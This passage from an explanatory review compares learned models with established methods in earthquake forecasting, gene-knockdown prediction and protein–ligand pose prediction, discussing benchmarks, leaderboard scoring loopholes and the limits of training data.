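The 2018 network mapped a year of aftershocks at once, without modeling their timing. Newer models are direct alternatives to ETAS. Many are *neural point processes*, which also use a rate that changes after every earthquake but replace some or all of the ETAS formula with a neural network.

Researchers usually compare such models by log-likelihood. For each model, they add up the logarithm of the rate it forecast at the time and place of each observed earthquake, then subtract the total number of earthquakes it forecast. The subtraction stops a model from scoring well just by forecasting high rates everywhere. The difference between two models' scores, divided by the number of observed earthquakes, is the information gain. A gain of 0.1 means that one model assigned about 10 per cent more probability per earthquake to what happened than the other did.

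Early tests of neural point processes were weak. Stockman and colleagues found that a widely used benchmark for Japan left out the period containing the magnitude 9.0 Tohoku earthquake of 2011, because its creators considered those sequences outliers. It also alternated training and test periods, so a model could learn from the aftershocks of an earthquake it was later tested on. Nobody had used the benchmark to compare the models with ETAS.

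The EarthquakeNPP benchmark uses California catalogues from 1971 to 2021 and always tests models on later years than those they were trained on. None of the five neural models tested beat ETAS overall. Some came close on timing, and a few did slightly better on certain catalogues, but ETAS was better on location. The neural models did best in quiet periods, when the background rate drifts but ETAS assumes it is constant, and worst after large earthquakes, when forecasts matter most.

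This is weaker evidence against neural networks than it may seem, because none of the five models used the magnitudes of past earthquakes, and two of them used only the previous 20 events. ETAS uses the magnitude of every earthquake in the catalogue. Stockman and colleagues recommended adding magnitudes, longer memory and the known scaling laws.

### Where learned models now win

*Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents a hybrid along these lines, called Fusion. Its neural network takes as input the last 20 earthquakes and the number of earthquakes that a fitted ETAS model predicts. The network therefore gets magnitude scaling and a long memory without having to learn them.

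Xiong and colleagues tested Fusion on the 2016–2017 earthquakes in central Italy. The models always forecast earthquakes of magnitude 3 or above, but the number of smaller ones in their input varied. When the input included earthquakes down to about magnitude 1.2, Fusion forecast timing better than both ETAS and a purely neural model. When the input left out most of the small earthquakes, ETAS was often as good or better. Fusion also had the best timing scores on five California catalogues, but in those tests only Fusion received the small earthquakes, not ETAS. Xiong and colleagues justify this difference by noting that ETAS needs a complete catalogue, and detectors miss many small earthquakes after a large one. So part of Fusion's advantage is that it can use incomplete data.

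Fusion improved forecasts of when the next sizeable earthquake would come, but it did not improve on the Gutenberg–Richter law for magnitudes. It doesn't forecast locations.

Location is the strength of QuakeGen, which Zhu (2026), in *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models*, trained on 2,046 earthquake sequences from around the world. QuakeGen is a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. It receives maps of the earthquakes in the month before a mainshock and the first 1.6 hours after it, and generates possible maps of the aftershocks to come. Zhu tested it on 80 mainshocks from 2024 and 2025 against the Reasenberg–Jones model, which the US Geological Survey uses for its public forecasts and which combines the Omori–Utsu and Gutenberg–Richter laws. A second version, trained on southern California, faced ETAS models fitted to each of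 two areas there. Higher scores are better:

| Test | Rival | Location: QuakeGen | Location: rival | Timing: QuakeGen | Timing: rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide, 3 hours | Reasenberg–Jones | 3.65 | 2.23 | 4.48 | 4.47 |
| Worldwide, 2 days | Reasenberg–Jones | 2.28 | 1.54 | 2.70 | 2.62 |
| Worldwide, 30 days | Reasenberg–Jones | 1.64 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.53 |
| California, 1 day | ETAS | 1.66 | 1.49 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
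| California, 7 days | ETAS | 1.64 | 1.33 | 0.48 | 0.33 |

At 30 days, the worldwide gain in location corresponds to roughly twice as much probability in the places where aftershocks occurred. After the magnitude 7.5 earthquake on Japan's Noto Peninsula in 2024, the aftershocks stretched about 150 kilometres along a line. QuakeGen reproduced the line from the early aftershocks, while the Reasenberg–Jones forecast was a broad circle. The three-hour result is less impressive than it looks, because the forecast window starts at the mainshock and the input already covered more than half of that window.

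QuakeGen's gains over ETAS are smaller in California, and Zhu describes the two models as matched. The task is easier for ETAS there because a dense catalogue already traces the faults, and the circles around many small earthquakes together form a line. Still, one QuakeGen model did at least as well as two separately fitted ETAS models.

QuakeGen has some seismology built in, although Zhu presents it as learning from data alone. The worldwide version scales each map to the rupture length expected from an empirical formula, so a magnitude 5 earthquake gets a map 32 kilometres across and a magnitude 8 gets one 800 kilometres across. Without this scaling, the network would have to learn that great earthquakes resemble larger versions of small ones, with only a handful of great earthquakes to learn from.

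Learned models can also be faster. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Geophysical Insights for Earthquake Forecasting* (2025) describes one network that was about as accurate as ETAS in California and 2,000 to 4,000 times faster to fit and run.

Small gains need careful checking, though. *Evaluating Neural Probabilistic Forecasts of Sparse Earthquake Counts* (Alim, 2026) re-examined Alim's previously published neural forecast of weekly earthquake counts in the mountains of Central Asia. Most of the network's advantage over a linear model disappeared once the linear model had a separate baseline rate for each grid cell. The remaining gain of 3.4 per cent came from one week in one cell, out of 4,420 cell-weeks. Without that cell-week, the network was 0.7 per cent worse than the linear model.

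Xiong and Zhu also tested their models on earthquakes that had already happened. A stricter test is to issue forecasts in advance. *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with decadal prospective observations in California* reports such a test of 27 models, which produced more than 50,000 next-day forecasts between 2007 and 2018. *A decade-long pseudo-prospective evaluation of UCERF3-ETAS next-day seismicity forecasts* (Serafini, Bayona and colleagues, 2026) later found that a newer version of ETAS usually beat these older models over the same period. But during swarms, which are clusters of earthquakes without a clear mainshock, it did no better than models that take part of their pattern directly from the data. Swarms may therefore be a good place for learned models to improve on ETAS.

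### Why detection was easier to learn

Neural networks have succeeded much more clearly at detecting earthquakes. To locate an earthquake, seismologists need to know when its waves reached several stations. The classical automatic method compares the signal's recent strength with its longer-term average and reports a detection when the ratio crosses a threshold, but it misses many small earthquakes. Another method, template matching, finds about ten times as many earthquakes but recognises only waveforms that resemble earlier ones.

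PhaseNet, which Zhu and Gregory Beroza published in 2018, learned to pick out wave arrivals from seismograms that analysts had labelled. According to Zhu, similar networks have trained on millions of labelled seismograms. They now pick arrivals about as reliably as an analyst, and the resulting catalogues contain up to ten times as many earthquakes as earlier ones.

PhaseNet and QuakeGen both use a U-Net, a standard network for images and signals, so the network design doesn't explain the difference. The data are very different. Analysts have labelled wave arrivals for decades, and every earthquake adds examples at many stations, whereas DeVries and colleagues had 118 mainshocks. New seismograms also look much like old ones, since they often come from the same instruments and faults, while a large mainshock may break a fault that has no comparable earthquake on record.

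Detection is also easier than forecasting because the wave is already in the recording and an analyst can check the answer. A forecast concerns an event that hasn't happened yet and may depend on stresses no instrument has measured, so even a perfect model's forecasts would be uncertain.

Better detection helps forecasting, as Fusion's use of small earthquakes shows, but it adds almost no large earthquakes to the data because seismologists were already recording those. QuakeGen's training data contained 2.2 million earthquakes but very few great mainshocks. When a magnitude 8.8 earthquake, the largest in the test set, struck Kamchatka in 2025, QuakeGen captured only the central part of the rupture and forecast too few aftershocks.

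## Gene knockdowns in cells: millions of cells, few experiments

Cell biologists can run an experiment whenever they like, whereas seismologists have to wait for large earthquakes. They can turn down a chosen gene in a dish of human cells, then count the RNA in hundreds of thousands of those cells. Several groups have trained foundation models on millions of cells, because biology seemed to have enough data to repeat the success of large language models. Many of these models predict the result of an untried experiment no better than a linear formula does, and some do worse.

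### Turning down a gene and counting the RNA

To use a gene, a cell copies it into RNA, which usually serves as the template for a protein. In *CRISPR interference* (CRISPRi), researchers give the cell a disabled version of the DNA-cutting protein Cas9 and a short guide RNA that matches the start of one gene. The protein binds there and obstructs the copying, so the cell makes much less RNA from that gene, which is called a *knockdown*. A related method, CRISPR activation, makes the cell produce more RNA from the gene. Biologists call both kinds of change *perturbations*.

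Single-cell RNA sequencing measures the result and produces a table with one row per cell and one column per gene. Each entry is the number of RNA molecules of that gene detected in that cell. Public databases hold such counts for over 100 million cells (Ahlmann-Eltze, Barkmann and colleagues, 2026, *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data*). The counts are noisy and contain many zeros, partly because the method misses some molecules.

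Perturb-seq combines the two. Researchers add a mixture of guides to a pool of cells, and the sequencer reads each cell's guide along with its RNA, so one pool can test hundreds of genes. Sequencing destroys the cell, so researchers can't measure the same cell before and after the knockdown. They compare the average of all cells that received a given guide with the average of control cells, whose guides match no gene.

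A model gets some control cells and the name of a gene, and it has to predict how the activity of every other gene changes when researchers knock that gene down. Researchers have to intervene to learn what a gene does to the others, because atlases of undisturbed cells show only which genes rise and fall together.

Data on interventions are scarce. In 2025 the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, measured about 300,000 stem cells for a competition, with about a thousand cells for each of 300 knockdowns. All the cells came from one cell line (a population of identical cells that laboratories keep growing). The data set therefore has 300 independent observations for predicting the effect of a new knockdown, but only one for predicting how another type of cell would respond. A widely used data set by Thomas Norman and colleagues covers 100 single genes and 124 pairs.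 Those 100 genes could form 4,950 pairs, and all human genes could form about 200 million.

### Adding two numbers

The best-known test of the foundation models is by Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*. They tested seven models:

- scGPT and scFoundation, foundation models whose developers had presented them as able to predict perturbations;
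- Geneformer, scBERT and UCE, foundation models built for other purposes, which the researchers adapted by adding a linear output layer;
- GEARS, a neural network that uses a database of known gene functions;
- CPA, an older neural network without such knowledge.

For pairs of genes, they used Norman's data, in which CRISPR activation had turned the genes up. The models trained on all 100 single perturbations and 62 of the pairs, and the other 62 pairs served as the test. One baseline predicted no change from the control cells. The other, the *additive baseline*, added up the effects of the two single perturbations:

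prediction for A and B together = value with A + value with B − control value

The values are logarithms. Suppose a third gene has a value of 5 in control cells on a base-2 scale, 6 when researchers turn up gene A, and 7 when they turn up gene B. Turning up A therefore doubles the third gene's activity, and turning up B quadruples it. The additive baseline, which uses no data on pairs, predicts 6 + 7 − 5 = 8 when they turn up both, an eightfold increase over control cells.

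All seven models had substantially larger errors than this baseline. The researchers measured error over the 1,000 most active genes and got the same overall result with other measures and other sets of genes.

The additive baseline cannot show where two genes interact, which may be what biologists most want to know. In the example, a measured value of 6.5 would mean the two genes were buffering each other, and a value of 10 would mean they were acting in synergy. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues found 5,035 such interactions among 124,000 combinations of a gene pair and a measured gene, about 4 per cent. None of the neural networks was better at finding them than the "no change" baseline, which detects some buffering by accident, because predicting 5 where the sum is 8 amounts to predicting very strong buffering. The networks rarely predicted synergy, and when they did, they were usually wrong.

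A harder task is to predict the effect of perturbing a gene that was not perturbed in the training data. With no measured effects to add up, the researchers used two other baselines. The first always predicted the average of all the training perturbations. The second was a linear model that described each gene by ten numbers and fitted a 10-by-10 grid of weights relating the perturbed genes to the measured ones. On three data sets from two cell lines, none of the deep learning models consistently beat either baseline.

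The researchers then gave the linear model the numerical descriptions of genes (*embeddings*) that scGPT and scFoundation had learned from millions of undisturbed cells. With these, it performed as well as or better than scGPT itself, but not consistently better than with descriptions computed from the small training set. Descriptions computed from perturbations in a different data set, usually of the other cell line, improved the predictions every time. They helped more than the descriptions learned from undisturbed cells, although they came from fewer than two thousand experiments.

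Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues took some care to be fair. They asked the models' developers to check their code, and when a correction from CPA's developers made CPA's results worse, they reported the original, better results. But they used only four data sets from two cell lines, which is a narrow basis for judging a whole field.

### Were the scores at fault?

Some researchers replied that the baselines had won because of the metrics used. *Diversity by Design* (2025) argues that common metrics give good scores to models that predict an uninformative average. Most genes barely respond to most perturbations, so a model that never predicts anything unusual gets a low average error. The paper proposes metrics that focus on the genes that do respond, and a training method that penalises a model for predicting the same response to every perturbation.

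This criticism of the metrics is right, but the models also do poorly on a popular alternative, the *Pearson delta*. This is the correlation, across genes, between the predicted and the measured change from the control cells, so 1 means that the pattern of change is exactly right and 0 means no relationship. *Systema* (Viñas Torné, Wiatrak and colleagues, 2025) compared CPA, GEARS and scGPT with the average of all perturbed cells on ten data sets. For single genes not seen in training, the average had the highest Pearson delta on all ten.

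Many perturbations have much the same effect. In one cell line, 46 per cent of the perturbed cells were in the G1 phase, the stage of growth before a cell copies its DNA, compared with 25 per cent of the control cells. Many different knockdowns damage the chromosomes of these cells, which then stop dividing. If a model has learned only that perturbed cells stop dividing, its predictions will correlate well with the measurements for nearly every gene, even if it has learned nothing about what each gene does. Some data sets have this problem because the researchers chose genes that all belong to the same process.

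When Viñas Torné and colleagues scored only the effects specific to each perturbation, both the averages and the deep models scored worse, and predicting the effects of perturbing unseen genes turned out to be much harder than the usual scores suggest. Some models could partly recover the effects of groups of genes with related functions.

Newer models have done better, at least in their developers' tests. *PerturbDiff* (2026), which uses a diffusion model, beat all the other models tested on nearly all of the 12 metrics on two very large data sets, one of blood cells and one of drug treatments (Tahoe-100M). On the smaller data set of gene knockdowns by Joseph Replogle and colleagues, it came second. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?*, report the best results so far on a standard benchmark, with the largest gains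 on unseen pairs of genes.

Linear models have been improving too. *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (2026) presents a deep model with a Pearson delta of 0.460, the highest of the deep models compared, but a linear model reached 0.515. The linear model represented genes with embeddings from a large language model, which contain some of what biologists have written about each gene. This crude way of building scientific knowledge into a model seems to help.

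### Why a simple regression keeps up

*A low-rank decoder bottleneck bounds reliability in foundation-model perturbation prediction* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines why simple methods match one of the leading designs, the Arc Institute's State model. State's encoder, a foundation model, turns each control cell into a list of numbers. Its decoder combines these numbers with a description of the perturbation and predicts what the cells will look like afterwards. Zhang and colleagues paired the same type of decoder with three different encoders and tested it on knockdowns in four cell lines.

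In principle, the decoder could adjust every control cell differently. Its first attention layer, the part that compares the cells with one another, hardly does so. For a given knockdown, it adds nearly the same list of numbers to every cell, only scaled up or down. In the language of linear algebra, the layer's output is close to rank one, meaning that it varies along a single direction. The researchers tested how much this direction matters in three ways:

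- They deleted everything in the layer's output except that direction. For two of the three encoders, average accuracy changed by at most 0.003.
- They swapped the directions of two knockdowns that the decoder predicted well and that had dissimilar effects. In at least 90 per cent of such pairs, again with those two encoders, the prediction came out closer to the effect of the other knockdown.
- They allowed the layer to use only a few fixed directions estimated from the training knockdowns. Accuracy held up with at most 32 of them, out of 328 dimensions.

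In this *low-rank bottleneck*, much of the decoder's information about a knockdown passes through a few directions set by the training data, so the decoder has difficulty representing effects that those directions don't capture. The bottleneck is clearest with the SE-600M encoder, where switching off the layer's output reduces accuracy to nearly zero. With the Tahoe-x1 encoder, accuracy drops by only about a third, because some of the information bypasses the layer.

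For comparison, the researchers fitted a ridge regression, a linear model with a penalty on large weights, to the decoder's inputs. The table gives the average Pearson delta over the four cell lines. A knockdown is "far" if its measured effect had a cosine distance above 0.5 from every effect in the training data for that cell line, where 0 means the same pattern and 1 means an unrelated one.

| Predictor | All held-out knockdowns | Far from training |
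|---|---|---|
| Average training response | 0.257 | 0.073 |
| CPA | 0.384 | 0.117 |
| SE-600M encoder, full decoder | 0.374 | 0.093 |
| SE-600M, one direction kept | 0.372 | 0.092 |
| SE-600M, ridge regression | 0.377 | 0.148 |
| Tahoe-x1 encoder, full decoder | 0.438 | 0.140 |
| Tahoe-x1, one direction kept | 0.435 | 0.142 |
| Tahoe-x1, ridge regression | 0.398 | 0.159 |
| scGPT encoder, full decoder | 0.337 | 0.071 |
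| scGPT, one direction kept | 0.265 | 0.039 |
| scGPT, ridge regression | 0.367 | 0.140 |

Across all the knockdowns, the regression scores within 0.04 of the full decoder with every encoder, and does better with two of the three. On knockdowns far from the training data, it does better with all three, although no method is much use there. For example, *RPL6* codes for part of the ribosome, which makes the cell's proteins. The training data included other ribosome genes with similar effects, so the decoder predicted the effects of knocking down *RPL6* well. The training data had no genes with effects similar to those of *SNAPC5*, and the decoder predicted that knockdown poorly with every encoder.

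A decoder without the bottleneck probably would not fix the problem. In the table, the ridge regression has no attention layer and CPA has a different design, yet both also lose most of their accuracy far from the training data. The bottleneck looks more like a symptom of training on a limited set of responses than the root cause.

The models also fail to use everything the training data contain. Zhang and colleagues built an "oracle" that uses the measured effect of a test knockdown to find the five most similar effects in the training data, then averages them. It beat the decoder by 0.137 on average. *The Delta Gap* (2026) reports a wider gap on Replogle's data, where a similar oracle scored 0.592 and the version without access to the answer scored 0.211. Using the answer to choose neighbours inflates an oracle's score a little, but the training data often do contain responses like the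 right one, and the models fail to identify them.

Because predictions depend on neighbours, the distance between a prediction and the nearest training response indicates how far to trust it. This distance had an average absolute correlation of 0.81 with accuracy, and the 10% of predictions closest to the training data were about twice as accurate as the average. The distance was a less reliable guide when the researchers removed a whole family of related genes from training, which is closer to how a biologist exploring something new would use it.

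### The 2025 challenge and its leaderboard

The Arc Institute used its 300,000 stem cells for the first Virtual Cell Challenge. The organisers hoped for an advance like AlphaFold, the program that made protein structures predictable enough for everyday use. Teams received the results for 150 knockdowns, tuned their models on a public leaderboard with 50 more, and then predicted a final 100 (BiopharmaTrend, 2025). More than 1,200 teams submitted predictions.

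Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* describes the three metrics, each scored relative to a simple baseline:

- The *differential expression score* measured whether a model picked out the genes that really change.
- The *perturbation discrimination score* measured whether the prediction for a knockdown was closer to the true result of that knockdown than to the results of the others.
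- The *mean absolute error* was the average error over all genes.

Almost every model did worse than the baseline on the third metric, but the rules did not penalise scores below the baseline, so teams could ignore it. They could then exploit the discrimination score, which measured closeness by adding up the absolute differences over all genes. With only two genes, for example, one knockdown might change them by (4, 4) and another by (1, −1). If a model predicts (0.5, 0.5) for the first knockdown, the differences add up to 7 from the right answer and only 2 from the wrong one, so the model fails. Multiplying the prediction by 100 gives (50, 50), which is 92 from the right answer and 100 from the wrong one. The model now passes, although its error per gene has risen from 3.5 to 46. With a large enough multiplier, only the signs of the predicted changes affect the ranking.

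Participants noticed that the scoring could be gamed. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reported that simple transformations could multiply a score several-fold, and that transformed random data sometimes outscored the top models. Some leading teams gave their entries names such as "Leaderboard Hacker" (LaPierre, *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*). The organisers didn't want to change the rules midway, so they added a separate prize for the best average rank over seven metrics.

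These tricks didn't fully determine the rankings, since doing well on the differential expression score still required some real biology. A team from the Chinese company BioMap won first place with an entry that combined a foundation model with plain statistics, such as how often each gene had responded to the training knockdowns. The team said that "purely AI-based approaches did not consistently outperform statistical baselines" on two of the three metrics. The third-placed entry was a statistical method that averaged responses from other cell lines and scaled them to suit the discrimination score. However, the extra prize went to a neural network that Altos Labs had trained on about 7 million cells, so deep learning did well when the scoring was harder to exploit. Models that needed little compute were not far behind. *14th place in the Arc Virtual Cell Challenge*, by pablormier, describes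 one that trained in minutes without private data.

### The 2026 challenge and six unfamiliar cell lines

The second challenge was harder and more useful. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) explains that biologists often care about cells they can't easily experiment on, such as rare cell types or diseased cells that don't survive in a dish. Teams therefore had to predict the effects of knockdowns in six cell lines, three for the leaderboard and three for the final. They received control cells and a list of genes, but no knockdown data from any of the six lines. The final ranking combined six metrics.

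DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026), a Chinese report on the results and Arc's analysis of them, gives the final scores. Illumina, which makes sequencing machines, won with 0.4399. Two independent researchers competing as FlowState came second with 0.3348, and a team from the drug company Xaira came third with 0.3263. Second and seventh place were only 0.0198 apart.

The final used new cell lines, but nearly all of its 300 genes had already been knocked down in other cells. A public screen of one common cell line included 277 of them, and data on two other lines included 298. The top five teams all looked up what a knockdown had done in other cells and adjusted the result to the new cell line. Even Xaira, whose foundation model had trained on more than 37 million cells, combined the model's output with measured responses and then applied a statistical correction.

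The models were weakest at this adjustment. Measured responses to knocking down the same gene in different cell lines had a similarity of only 0.55, but the ten best models on the leaderboard data predicted similarities between 0.77 and 0.89. The models had learned what cells have in common and much less of what makes each type different. They also predicted too many effects. In those data, a real knockdown typically changed between 22 and 44 genes significantly, whereas Illumina's model predicted about 500 and Xaira's about 130.

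David Burke, who advises Arc on AI, said at the awards event that the models did not yet add much to a direct measurement from another cell line. This is disappointing for a "virtual cell", but a method that transfers known responses to cells nobody can experiment on would still be useful.

### Too few conditions, missing measurements or the wrong objective

The simplest explanation for this record is that the data cover too few conditions, and most of the evidence fits it. Accuracy falls steadily as responses differ more from those in the training data, and extra perturbation data helped where extra undisturbed cells did not. Tahoe-x1, the best of the three encoders that Zhang and colleagues tested, had perturbations in its training data. Small amounts of the right data also help a lot. The model in *How Far Can Linear Go?* (Sharma and Zelezniak, 2026) starts from the average response to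 a knockdown in other cell lines and applies a linear correction with 930 adjustable numbers. As few as ten measured knockdowns are enough to adapt it to a new cell line.

RNA counts may also leave out something essential. In *Simple models outperform single-cell foundation models on downstream benchmarks*, Souza and Mehta (2026) note that a protein's sequence contains almost all the information needed to determine its shape, whereas a cell's behaviour depends on more than its RNA counts, including signals from its surroundings and what happens to RNA and proteins after the cell has made them. Viñas Torné and colleagues add the packing of the DNA and how well the guide worked. If two cell lines have similar RNA but differ in these respects, no model can predict their different responses from RNA alone, however much data it has. This could explain why the 2026 predictions were too similar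 across cell lines, but so could the small number of cell lines available for training. To find out which, researchers would have to add the missing measurements and see whether predictions improve. For new knockdowns in a familiar cell line, the oracle results suggest that missing measurements are not yet the main limit.

The training objective may also be wrong. Foundation models for cells learn by reconstructing gene activity, most of which is unrelated to any perturbation, so they can do well while ignoring the small part that matters. Jiang and colleagues tested this by training a linear classifier to identify the perturbed gene from a model's description of a cell. The classifier did worse with descriptions from UCE, scFoundation and Geneformer than with a standard linear compression of the raw data, so the foundation models had made information in the data harder to find. The team's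 own model uses control cells to separate background gene activity from the response to a perturbation, which may account for its gains on unseen pairs.

A poor training objective is a good explanation for why 100 million cells have helped so little. It explains the failures far from the training data less well, because State's decoder trains directly on perturbations and still fails there. The shortage of conditions explains those failures better. Training models on many more cell lines will make it clearer how much the missing measurements matter.

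That test has begun. Illumina (2026) attributed its victory to its Billion Cell Atlas, a proprietary collection of CRISPR perturbations that, according to DeepTech深科技, covers more than 200 disease-related cell lines. Illumina's lead of 0.105 over second place was about five times the gap between second and seventh. This is the best evidence so far that more data of the right kind improves predictions. Others are investing in data too. Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) announced that the non-profit Biohub, US government agencies and technology companies are jointly committing $1.8 billion to data, computing and new measurement methods.

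The case for the atlas is weaker than the size of Illumina's lead suggests. Illumina also had a careful statistical method for deciding which earlier experiments to trust, and nobody has run that method on public data alone to show how much of the lead came from the atlas. Xaira also had a large private collection, but it finished behind FlowState, a two-person team that had cleaned and combined 222 public data sets from 86 cell contexts. An atlas can also raise scores by making it more likely that the collection already includes a similar cell line. This is useful, but it reduces the need to extrapolate without making the model better at extrapolating.

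This may be good enough for single knockdowns. At a thousand cells per knockdown, a billion cells would cover 5,000 genes in each of 200 cell lines. Covering every pair of human genes at the same rate would take 200 billion cells for one cell line, so researchers studying combinations will need models that can predict responses unlike those already measured.

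## Drug molecules binding to proteins: after the success of AlphaFold

The organisers of the Virtual Cell Challenge hoped to repeat the success of AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for it. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, also predicts how a small molecule such as a drug fits into a protein. The data for this task are very different, although it looks like a modest extension of the original problem. Models of this kind have been much less reliable on unfamiliar cases.

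### Why protein shapes could be learned

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, and most chains fold into a particular shape. For decades, experimenters have worked out these shapes and deposited them in one public archive, the Protein Data Bank. In *Starting at Go*, Rothman (2023) counts this work among the foundations of AlphaFold, along with earlier statistical methods inspired by biology.

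The field also had an unusually good test. Since 1994, a competition called CASP has asked teams to predict protein structures that experimenters are still working out, so no team can train on the answers. The teams are given the proteins' sequences, and independent assessors score the predictions. *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy* reports that accuracy improved slowly until 2016 and that difficult proteins remained out of reach. In 2020, AlphaFold 2 scored 244.0 on the competition's summed measure and the runner-up scored 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*.

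The archive alone would probably not have been enough. Biologists have also sequenced billions of proteins without determining their shapes, and evolution has left clues to the shapes in those sequences. Suppose positions 10 and 50 touch in the folded protein, and the attraction between a positive amino acid (K) and a negative one (E) helps to hold the fold together. A mutation that puts a second E at position 10 makes the two positions repel each other. Organisms with that mutation tend to do badly unless position 50 also changes, so related species end up with matching pairs:

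| Species | Position 10 | Position 30 | Position 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K | A | E |
| 2 | K | S | E |
| 3 | E | A | K |
| 4 | E | S | K |

A simple way to find such pairs is to compute the mutual information between two columns:

MI = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

where p(a, b) is the share of species with amino acid a in one column and b in the other. For positions 10 and 50, the result is 1 bit, because knowing one amino acid tells us the other. For positions 10 and 30, it is zero. Real alignments contain many more sequences and are messier. Related species share ancestors, so they are not independent observations. And if position 10 touches 50 and 50 touches 80, then 10 and 80 may vary together without touching. Researchers therefore fit a statistical model to all the positions at once to separate direct from indirect links. The first AlphaFold already used such correlations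 when it won CASP in 2018, as *An Overview of Alphafold's Breakthrough* describes.

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, whose design suits this kind of evidence. Its first part, the Evoformer, works on two tables, one of aligned sequences and one with an entry for every pair of positions. It updates each pair's entry using the entries that connect both positions to a third, since the three distances must form a triangle. If A is 5 ångströms (Å) from B, and B is 5 Å from C, then A and C can't be more than 10 Å apart. (An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a bond between two carbon atoms is about 1.5 Å long.) The second part treats each amino acid as a rigid piece and moves the pieces into place. It is built so that rotating the whole protein rotates the prediction and changes nothing else. The network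 then feeds its output back in three times to refine it.

With this evidence and design, AlphaFold 2 can predict the structures of difficult proteins that resemble nothing in the archive. *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* (Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) credits the evolutionary signal for this, and notes that AlphaFold 2 does worse on "orphan" proteins, which have too few known relatives to provide that signal.

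### What changes for a small molecule

Most drugs are molecules of a few dozen atoms that bind in a pocket on a protein. Chemists call such a molecule a *ligand*, and its position and shape in the pocket its *pose*. A newly designed ligand has no relatives in other species, so there is no alignment to learn from. The protein's own alignment may help to locate the pocket, but it gives little information about the new ligand's pose.

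The archive also has far fewer structures of proteins with drug-like ligands, and many of them nearly repeat one another. Early networks for this task trained on about 16,000 to 19,000 complexes, each a protein with its ligand. In a set of 2,600 recent complexes that Škrinjar and colleagues collected, one group of close relatives contained 171 structures of the main protease of the COVID-19 virus, and another contained 136 protein kinases. There are therefore far fewer independent observations than complexes.

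The established rivals are *docking* programs such as AutoDock Vina and Gold. A docking program keeps the protein more or less fixed and tries many poses, bending the ligand only at bonds that can rotate. It scores each pose with a formula that rewards favourable contacts and penalises clashes. Researchers usually count a pose as correct if its root-mean-square deviation from the experimental one is less than 2 Å:

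RMSD = √( (1/N) Σ |xᵢ − yᵢ|² )

where xᵢ and yᵢ are the predicted and true positions of atom i, and N is the number of atoms.

### Correct positions for impossible molecules

By this measure, several neural networks appeared to have overtaken docking. Buttenschoen, Morris and Deane (2023), in *PoseBusters*, compared five of them with Vina and Gold and also checked whether the predicted molecules were physically plausible. Among other things, a pose had to meet these conditions:

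- the atoms, bonds and left- or right-handedness match the real molecule;
- bond lengths and angles are at most 25 per cent outside their normal limits;
- aromatic rings are flat to within 0.25 Å;
- less than 7.5 per cent of the ligand's volume overlaps the protein.

They ran the methods on 85 well-known complexes, many of which were in the networks' training data, and on 308 newer ones that none of the networks had been trained on. The table shows five of the seven methods.

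| Method | Known complexes: within 2 Å | Known complexes: within 2 Å and plausible | New complexes: within 2 Å and plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 67% | 64% | 55% |
| AutoDock Vina | 58% | 56% | 58% |
| DiffDock (network) | 72% | 47% | 12% |
| Uni-Mol (network) | 45% | 12% | almost none |
| TankBind (network) | 59% | 6% | almost none |

Buttenschoen and colleagues then let the ligand's atoms relax under a *force field*, a formula for the energy of an arrangement of atoms. This repaired many of the networks' poses, so the networks had been missing some physics that was easy to add. But DiffDock, the best network, still performed worse than both docking programs after the repair. For proteins unlike any in the training data, the networks produced almost no poses that were both correct and plausible, while the docking programs did about as well on them as on familiar proteins.

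The docking programs, though, received the protein in exactly the shape it takes around the true ligand, a shape drug researchers rarely know in advance. They also received a search region centred on that ligand, whereas DiffDock had to search the whole protein. The test is good evidence that the networks generalised badly, but it overstates how well docking would work in practice.

### Co-folding and similarity to the training data

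AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, needs neither advantage. It is a *co-folding* model, which predicts the protein and ligand together from the protein's sequence and the ligand's chemical structure. It starts with random atom positions and removes the noise step by step, as an image generator does with pixels. Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix work in much the same way. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* reports that, on a later version of the PoseBusters set, AlphaFold 3 placed 80.5 per cent of ligands within 2 Å, and 93.2 per cent when given the pocket's location. Vina places about 60 per cent within that distance.

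However, Škrinjar and colleagues found that 87 per cent of the PoseBusters complexes were fairly similar to complexes in the training data. They built a new benchmark, Runs N' Poses, from 2,600 complexes released after September 2021, when the training data of the four models ended. For each one, they looked for the most similar training complex, using the score

similarity = 100 × (share of the pocket that matches) × (overlap of the two ligand poses)

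where the overlap covers both shape and chemical features. If a training complex matches 90 per cent of the pocket and the ligand poses overlap by half, the similarity is 45. A prediction counted as correct if the ligand was within 2 Å and the distances between protein and ligand atoms were also accurate.

All four models became less accurate as similarity fell. A docking program given the true protein shape did about equally well across the whole range, so the unfamiliar complexes were not physically harder. The models usually found the pocket. Even at a similarity of only 30 to 40, the test protein shared on average more than 60 per cent of its sequence with its closest training match, so the main difficulty was placing a new ligand in a familiar pocket.

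The researchers also tried copying the ligand's pose from the most similar training complex and adjusting it to remove clashes. By RMSD alone, this was nearly as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on familiar complexes. But they used the true pose to find the most similar complex, so the method, like the oracles in the gene-knockdown tests, relied on information that would not be available in drug design.

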